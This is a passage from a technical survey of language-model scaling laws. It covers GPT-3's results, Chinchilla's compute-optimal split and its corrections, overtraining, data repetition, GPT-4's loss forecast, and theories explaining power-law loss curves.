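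Predictability was valuable in itself, because a company that knows roughly what loss a larger run will reach can at least decide in advance whether to pay for it. Hestness and colleagues wrote that better network designs depended on "unreliable epiphany", and saw more data and computation as the lower-risk way to improve.

The remaining reason was that the largest runs still cost far less than a large company could afford. Forethought attributes this view to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had worked on AlexNet, and to Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors. Both thought that runs thousands of times larger were feasible and that the possible benefits, such as automating much of human labor, would justify them. GPT-3 used roughly 75 times the compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. That increase should lower the loss by only 19% under the law for compute,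 yet Forethought describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively better. None of this proves that the next tenfold increase in compute will pay for itself, because the law predicts a model's loss and not its value.

### GPT-3 as a test of the forecast

Kaplan and colleagues' largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. To see whether the trend continued, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained each on 300 billion tokens. For the graph of loss, they added six smaller models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters.

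The loss continued to follow a power law as compute grew by another factor of about a hundred, with at most a slight deviation from the curve at the end. The new fit has an exponent of 0.048, compared with 0.050 for the earlier one. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reproduce the new fit in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The exact losses are not quite comparable, because GPT-3 trained on a different mixture of text and could process 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024. Even the largest model showed little overfitting, as the gap between its losses on training text and held-out text was only slightly wider than for smaller models.

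The advice to favor size also influenced GPT-3's design. The 2.7-billion-parameter version took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, because it was trained on far fewer tokens. But OpenAI did not follow the formula exactly. Extended to GPT-3's budget of about 3,640 petaflop-days, the formula gives roughly 500 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3 has. That budget was already about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to conflict.

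Brown and colleagues also wanted to know whether the falling loss made the models more useful. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 instead received an instruction, often with 10 to 100 solved examples, in the text it had to continue (the *prompt*), and its parameters did not change. Brown and colleagues call this *in-context learning*, and *few-shot* learning when the prompt contains several examples.

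| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples in the prompt generally helped large models more than small ones. On LAMBADA, they cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10 percentage points. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size both with and without examples, but faster with them. Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous measure. According to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University, GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do tasks from few or no examples.

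Some abilities improved abruptly although the loss fell smoothly. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions, 98.9% of two-digit subtractions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Memorization probably does not explain this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

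GPT-3's results weakened one argument against scaling. Other researchers had noted that a recent doubling in model size improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5%, and concluded that expanding hardware and data was the wrong approach. GPT-3 beat the previous best by 8 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. But it was more than ten times as large as the previous record holder, so the result does not show that the same gain now took a smaller increase in size.

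Size did not help with everything. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the models could reverse the letters of a word. It was unclear whether the examples in the prompt taught the model a new task or helped it recognize one it had learned in training. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach a limit, and suggested adding reinforcement learning or training on images.

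### The same curves for images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained transformers to predict sequences other than text. An image became a sequence of color values, so a picture of 32 × 32 pixels supplied 3,072 tokens. They also used about 100 hours of web video, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In these fields the loss followed a power law plus a constant, the fitted irreducible loss:

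| Data | Exponent of the removable loss, for compute | Fitted irreducible loss | Best number of parameters grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.14 | C^0.69 |
| Language, for comparison | 0.048 | None found | C^0.73 |

The exponent for language is not directly comparable with the others, because it describes the whole loss. Henighan and colleagues were more surprised by the last column than by the curves, because they had not expected the best division between size and data to be so similar for such different material. But they trained all these models in much the same way, so a flaw in the method could also have produced the similar exponents. They found the same conflict between the laws for compute and data that Kaplan and colleagues had found,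 and suggested that the best balance might change at larger scales.

The mathematics results are a reason for caution about the fitted constants. Each problem has one right answer, so no loss should be irreducible, yet the curve leveled off at 0.14. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which probably explains the constant. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder ones.

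Experiments on images gave some support to the idea that small reductions in loss can matter. Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to classify ImageNet pictures. Beyond about 10 million parameters, the prediction loss was close to its floor and improved very little as the models grew, but the classification error kept falling along a power law.

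## 2022 to 2024: how to divide compute between a larger model and longer training

After GPT-3, developers mostly followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend a growing budget on parameters. The largest models tripled in size within two years, but developers still trained them on 300 billion tokens or fewer:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
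| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues compiled these figures at DeepMind, the Google laboratory that had built Gopher, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that such models were several times too large for the compute used to train them, and that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better with the same compute.

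### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how the best number of parameters (N) and tokens (D) grow with compute (C):

1. **Follow the training curves.** They trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss so far, and then fitted a power law to the sizes of the winners.
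2. **Fix the compute.** For each of nine budgets, they trained models of many sizes and gave each as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text, so a graph of loss against size formed a valley. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
3. **Fit a formula.** They fitted one equation for the loss to all the final results and calculated the best split from it.

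| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

An exponent of 0.5 means that with four times the compute, a model should have twice as many parameters and train on twice as many tokens. The second method gave similar exponents for parameter count on two other datasets, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code.

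### Deriving the split from the formula

The formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, give these values for the constants:

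L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

(They differ from the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which contained errors described below.)

If the budget is fixed, choosing N also settles D, because C = 6ND means that D = C / (6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L = E + A × N^−α + B × (6N / C)^β

Raising N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where the slope with respect to N is zero:

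−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N, and writing 1/D for 6N/C, gives the condition for the best split:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Adding 1% to the parameters cuts the capacity term by about α percent. Paying for them with 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split, the gain and the cost are equal. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

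D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers of C are 0.5, and the number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. If α were 0.2 and β were 0.4, the capacity term would shrink more slowly than the data term, and N would have to grow as C^0.67 to keep them in balance. The fitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are so close that N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. The corrected formula gives these splits:

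| Compute (FLOP) | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 22 | 2.31 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 20 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 566 billion | 19 | 2.03 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.96 |

Developers usually remember the result as "20 tokens per parameter". When they split compute optimally between model size and training length, using ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

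### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted the operations in more detail, treat the two budgets as the same.

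According to the corrected formula, Gopher was too large and trained too little for the compute it used. Its removable loss is 0.18, of which 0.05 is due to limited capacity and 0.13 to limited training. Chinchilla's is 0.16, split about equally between the two. The formula also implies that a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute.

Chinchilla also did better on most tests of knowledge and reading:

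| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension, high school) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, five examples) | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

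On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and lost in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% overall. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also needs only about a quarter of Gopher's computation for each token it processes or generates.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a slightly better version of the Adam training method and a slightly different mixture of text. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its lower perplexity on standard texts than on its results on tests such as MMLU. A smaller experiment avoided some of these problems. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP, they trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size according to Kaplan and colleagues' law, and one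 of 2.80 billion, close to the best size by their own estimate. The two models had the same proportions and training settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues had reached different advice

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during a run because smaller steps near the end reduce the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate to decline over 130 billion tokens, and they used the loss at earlier points, when the rate was still high, to estimate the results of shorter runs. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have if the rate had declined fully by their end.

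Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result and then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the exponent for the growth of the best N with compute, on two collections of web text. (It starts near 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found before they corrected for batch size to get 0.73.)

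| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the decline in learning rate to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer converts the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment, but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues' *warmup*, the opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire best run for some small models. With batches of 524,000 tokens, the small models also received only a few hundred updates.

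Matching the decline in learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, made little difference to the exponent. The last row agrees with their law without any decline at all. (A declining learning rate does still lower the loss.)

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues' N leaves out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. For Chinchilla-style models, Pearce and Song estimate that

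total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters in total, but less than 5% of one with a billion. Leaving them out therefore understates the size of small models by a larger proportion. Because this error shrinks as models grow, the best size seems to rise more steeply with compute than it really does. When Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' law, left out the embeddings and simulated the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

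The two explanations differ in detail, and Porian and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to miscounting. But every cause they identified matters most for small models, and Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from small models to GPT-3's size. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes did not reveal the errors, because they changed the line's slope but left it looking straight.

### What the replication corrected

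Hoffmann and colleagues' third method did not quite agree with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. To investigate, they recovered 240 results from a graph in the paper by reading the position and color of each point, and fitted the formula again. They found two mistakes:

- The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. This looks harmless, but D is so large that the change raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.
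- The fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made them look small enough to ignore. The original team confirmed this.

The early stop also made the result look far too certain. The paper put the exponent of N between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction therefore strengthened the main conclusion. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues strengthened it further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), where they repeated the analysis with deliberately altered parameter counts and found that the main results survived sizable changes.

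The irreducible loss is less certain. The correction moved it from 1.69 to 1.82, a large change when a big model's removable loss is only 0.16. The form of the formula is also uncertain. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues found in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) that adding the capacity and data terms, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, left errors about three times as large as those of a formula in which the scarcer resource dominates. In their best fit, the irreducible loss fell to 0.5, the lowest value they allowed, so their data could not determine it. *Skaling* (2026) also combines the terms differently, and on one large set of published runs its error in forecasting bigger models was about a third of the original formula's. These refinements matter for forecasts of the loss, but they do not support the old advice to favor size.

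### Why firms train smaller models for longer

The compute-optimal split minimizes the loss for a given amount of *training* compute. A firm that offers its model to the public also pays each time someone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

Running a trained model takes two operations per parameter for each token, because it needs only the forward pass. The compute per token is proportional to N, the number of parameters, in both training and use. A smaller model therefore saves compute on every later token, but it has to train on more text to reach the same loss as a larger one.

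Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to send and receive 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. The corrected formula gives the following comparison with a model of 7 billion parameters that reaches the same loss, 2.10:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
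| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 82 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | 7.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |

Training the smaller model takes about 19% more compute, but the total for training and use is 28% lower. The smaller model's total falls below the larger model's after about 330 billion tokens of use. Sardana and colleagues worked through the same case with the original constants and found a saving of 17%. The size of the saving depends on the fit, but the smaller model uses less compute in total under both fits.

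Training a smaller model for longer can save a larger share of money than of operations. A chip that generates text one token at a time may spend most of its time waiting for data from memory and use as little as 1% of its computing capacity, compared with 40% to 60% in training. Sardana and colleagues estimate that for 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality but costs 36% more.

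According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 1.9 billion parameters could never reach a loss of 2.10, because training on more text does not reduce the capacity term. To test whether small models stop improving in practice, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary runs predicted. A developer who relied on such a formula would therefore overestimate the benefit of very long training. The loss of runs past the optimum can still be predicted if the formula is fitted to suitable examples. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) forecast the loss of a model trained on 32 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, using experiments that took 300 times less compute.

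Firms have trained models on far more tokens per parameter than the optimum. Meta trained its Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and its Llama 3 model with 8 billion on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues checked 257 models whose developers disclose both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for models with 10 to 100 billion. Developers of the leading commercial models often disclose neither figure. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that small models trained for a long time are also the better choice when a system makes many attempts at each question, because every attempt uses compute.

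So Chinchilla's ratio is the answer to a narrower question than the one most firms face. Its formula is still useful for the wider question, because firms can use it to calculate how much extra training a smaller model needs.

### When text runs short

Longer training needs more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG would need about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages don't have nearly that much. Developers can train the model on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an *epoch*.

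Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how repeating training data affects a model's loss. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made one pass over 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

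With more repetition, the benefit fades. Muennighoff and colleagues replace D in the loss formula with the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For a collection of 100 billion tokens, this gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
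|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion |

In the formula, excess parameters also lose value, and they do so faster than repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advise developers with limited text to put more of their extra compute into additional passes than into a larger model. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss when trained for more passes with the same compute. Adding computer code to the training text helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests in ordinary language.

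The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues assumes that repeating data never makes a model worse, but in practice it can, through ordinary overfitting. One of their own models, trained for 44 epochs, began to get worse partway through. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same with 300-million-parameter models trained on only 200 million tokens, and points out that Muennighoff and colleagues had excluded most such runs from their fit.

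Later work also suggests that the safe number of passes depends on the amount of unique data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, and shows in experiments with language models, that a larger dataset can be repeated more times. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models by unique tokens per parameter. Their estimate of R* is about 6 for a model with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, 15 for one with 100 and 27 for one with 400. None of their models overfitted within four epochs, though the largest had only 778 million parameters.

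Chinchilla's original formula predicts loss poorly when data are scarce. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) points out that its predicted loss grows without limit as the dataset shrinks. With 1,000 training tokens, even the corrected version predicts a loss above 160, whereas guessing at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 10.4. Bryant proposes a formula that levels off at the loss of an untrained guess, can represent overfitting, and accounts for the price of data. As text becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts toward a smaller dataset and more epochs.

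### GPT-4's loss, forecast in advance

A developer who has settled on a size, a dataset and a training method still has to decide whether the full run is worth its price. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for the successor to GPT-3. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L = a × C^b + c

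where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. Shortly after the full run began, and without using any results from it, the team extended the curve to GPT-4's budget. The final loss came out very close to the prediction. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

This was a demanding test. By the Chinchilla formula, 10,000 times the compute cuts the removable loss by about 80%, so the forecast depended on a good estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The training method also had to behave the same way at every size. OpenAI had designed its methods to do this, because a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

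The forecast reduced one risk for those paying for the run. If the loss had drifted above the expected curve, engineers would have had reason to suspect a fault and could have stopped before spending the rest of the money. But a successful forecast does not show that the chosen design is the best available, because a badly divided budget can also give a smooth curve, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' results.

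OpenAI also tried to forecast a measure closer to usefulness, the share of attempts at short programming problems that would pass an automatic check. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, it predicted GPT-4's results well on most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems, and the method only worked on problems that the small models solved at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero can't be extrapolated. On another test, called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

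OpenAI could not have predicted from the loss which other abilities would improve. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On AMC 12, a high school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 60 points out of 150, double GPT-3.5's 30, but on the easier AMC 10 it scored 30, below GPT-3.5's 36. Both models got the same grade on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the listed wrong answers, as well as to the right one.

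The forecast also could not predict the model's commercial value, because a lower loss on computer code does not show how many customers will pay, how much they will use the model or what a competitor will charge. Outsiders could learn even less from the forecast, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, and its graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Another firm could see that such a forecast was possible, but it had to train its own small models to make one.

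## 2020 to 2026: explanations of why loss falls as a power law

A fitted curve shows how fast the loss has fallen so far, but not why it fell, whether the trend will continue or what would make the curve steeper. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation. One attributes the power law to the data, which contain a few common patterns and a great many rare ones. The other attributes it to how the network stores information and turns scores into probabilities. None of these explanations is generally accepted, and Simon and colleagues describe the general understanding of deep learning as still primitive. The difference matters to developers because, if the data determine the curve's exponent, better data could make every later increase in scale more effective at reducing loss.

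### Common patterns first, rare ones later

The easiest account to derive comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text takes a large number of separate facts and skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a given pattern or not, and it learns the most common ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that if we rank the patterns from most to least common, pattern k comes up with frequency

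p_k = c × k^−(1+α)

where α is positive and c makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose that every missing pattern costs the same each time it comes up, and that a network has learned the first n patterns. The removable loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. An integral gives a good approximation to this sum:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ ∫ c × k^−(1+α) dk, from n to infinity = (c / α) × n^−α

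If each pattern takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α.

For data, assume that the network must see a pattern r times to learn it. In D examples, pattern k appears about D × p_k times, so the rarest pattern within reach is the one for which

D × c × n^−(1+α) = r, which gives n = (c × D / r)^(1/(1+α))

Putting this n into n^−α shows that the removable loss falls as D^−(α/(1+α)). The exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters, because learning twice as many patterns means learning some that are more than twice as rare.

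With α = 0.5 and r = 100, the sums come out as follows:

| Patterns learned | Frequency of the rarest one | Examples needed | Removable loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 260,000 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 8.3 million | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 260 million | 0.77% |

Each row requires ten times as many parameters as the row above but 32 times as much data, and has 68% less removable loss. These ratios correspond to exponents of 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data. Michaud and colleagues also get the smaller exponent for training steps, assuming that the time a network takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's frequency.

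Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, generalize the argument. They prove that the exponent for data is the same for any r. They also allow the number of patterns to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and depends on the network's design. The exponent for parameters then becomes γ × α, so a better design can raise it. The exponent for data still depends only on how common the patterns are.

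### How well the rare-pattern model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with the structure it assumes. Each input contained 100 random bits and a code for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask required the network to say whether three particular bits included an odd or an even number of 1s. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and training steps. Small networks roughly followed these predictions, although the results for parameters were noisier. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, usually the common ones first, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

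Their test on language was much less precise. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Loss fell as N^−0.083 across the six smallest of the seven models they tested, but the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the trend. By the argument above, the frequencies of the patterns should fall as k^−1.083. To check, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that produced similar slopes for the model's parameters. Similar slopes suggest that the model uses the same internal machinery. In one group, for example, each token continued a sequence of numbers.

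The sizes of the groups fell roughly as k^−1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. That range includes the expected value, but also very different ones. Increasing the parameters tenfold would remove 42% of the removable loss if α were 0.24, but only 17% if it were 0.083.

The simple model does badly on a sharper test, the relation between the two exponents. The corrected Chinchilla formula has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters, from which the model predicts an exponent of 0.348 / 1.348, or about 0.26, for data. The fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model also implies that the best number of tokens grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.35, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that tokens and parameters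 should grow at about the same rate.

The extra factor γ can correct this. With α = 0.58 and γ = 0.60, Zou and colleagues' theory reproduces both Chinchilla exponents. But two adjustable numbers can reproduce many pairs of exponents, so the match supports the theory only if someone measures α or γ independently. Zou and colleagues also suggest that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups gave conflicting advice because of different bottlenecks. That explanation may not be needed, since experiments in 2024 had already accounted for most of the conflict.

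The model's assumptions raise other difficulties. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes rather than all at once. Their model can explain this if several patterns help to predict each token, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, so it doesn't account for Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a larger network learns more from each token.

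### Dividing the space of inputs more finely

The geometric account starts from the similarity between inputs. A picture with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, but real pictures fill very little of that space. For example, in pictures of a clock with one hand, the angle of the hand determines every pixel, so all the pictures lie along a single curve. The *intrinsic dimension* of the data, d, is the number of independent ways it can vary, which is 1 for the clock pictures.

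Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network divides this smaller space into regions and fits a simple function in each. More parameters allow more regions. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper that Sharma and Kaplan co-wrote, extend the argument to data:

1. If D examples are spread through a d-dimensional space, the distance between neighbors is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples.
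2. Between examples, the network fills in the answer. If it does so with straight-line pieces and the true function is smooth, its error is proportional to the square of the distance.
3. For a typical loss, a small error adds a penalty proportional to its square. The loss is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the distance, or D^(−4/d).

The same reasoning gives N^(−4/d) for parameters. If d is 12, halving the distance takes 4,096 times as much data and makes the loss 16 times smaller, which is an exponent of 1/3. (The formal theorems guarantee only an exponent of at least 1/d. The value 4/d is an estimate for typical cases.)

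This account predicts equal exponents for parameters and data, which is closer to the Chinchilla fit than the simple rare-pattern model's prediction. But it explains little about language until someone measures d, the dimension of text. Inferring d from the parameter exponent gives about 11 or 12 with the corrected Chinchilla formula and about 53 with Kaplan and colleagues' law. Much of that gap probably comes from whether the formula includes an irreducible loss, so a fitted exponent is a poor guide to d.

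All of this concerns what Bahri and colleagues call the *resolution-limited* case, in which one resource is scarce, the other is plentiful, and a developer adds more of the scarce one. In the *variance-limited* case, the developer adds more of the plentiful one. Suppose a very small network has so much data that its loss is only 0.01 above the lowest value it can reach. Ten times the data would shrink that gap to about 0.001, but more data cannot bring the loss below that lowest value. The gap comes from chance differences between training samples, and it shrinks as 1/D for the same reason that the variance of an average shrinks as the sample grows. When a wide network has few examples, widening it further shrinks the gap as 1/width.

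Bahri and colleagues checked the variance-limited case by training networks of roughly 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on roughly 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for every design and dataset they tried. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two cases occur together, since the scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the other has the variance-limited one. The exponents fitted to language models, for both parameters and data, are far below 1, so their explanation must come from the resolution-limited case.

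The evidence for the resolution-limited prediction is mixed. Bahri and colleagues trained networks on data that another network had generated with a chosen number of dimensions, d, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets. According to the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma and Kaplan's estimates of the dimension predicted the exponent for parameters on some small datasets.

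Bahri and colleagues also varied the labels and the inputs separately. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, but adding random noise to the images of CIFAR-10 changed it considerably. This fits the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs rather than the task. The idea is harder to apply to text, because text consists of separate tokens and the distance between two passages has no obvious meaning. Zou and colleagues object that explanations based on smooth geometry leave out the many rare, distinct items in natural data.

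### Why weak patterns take so long to learn

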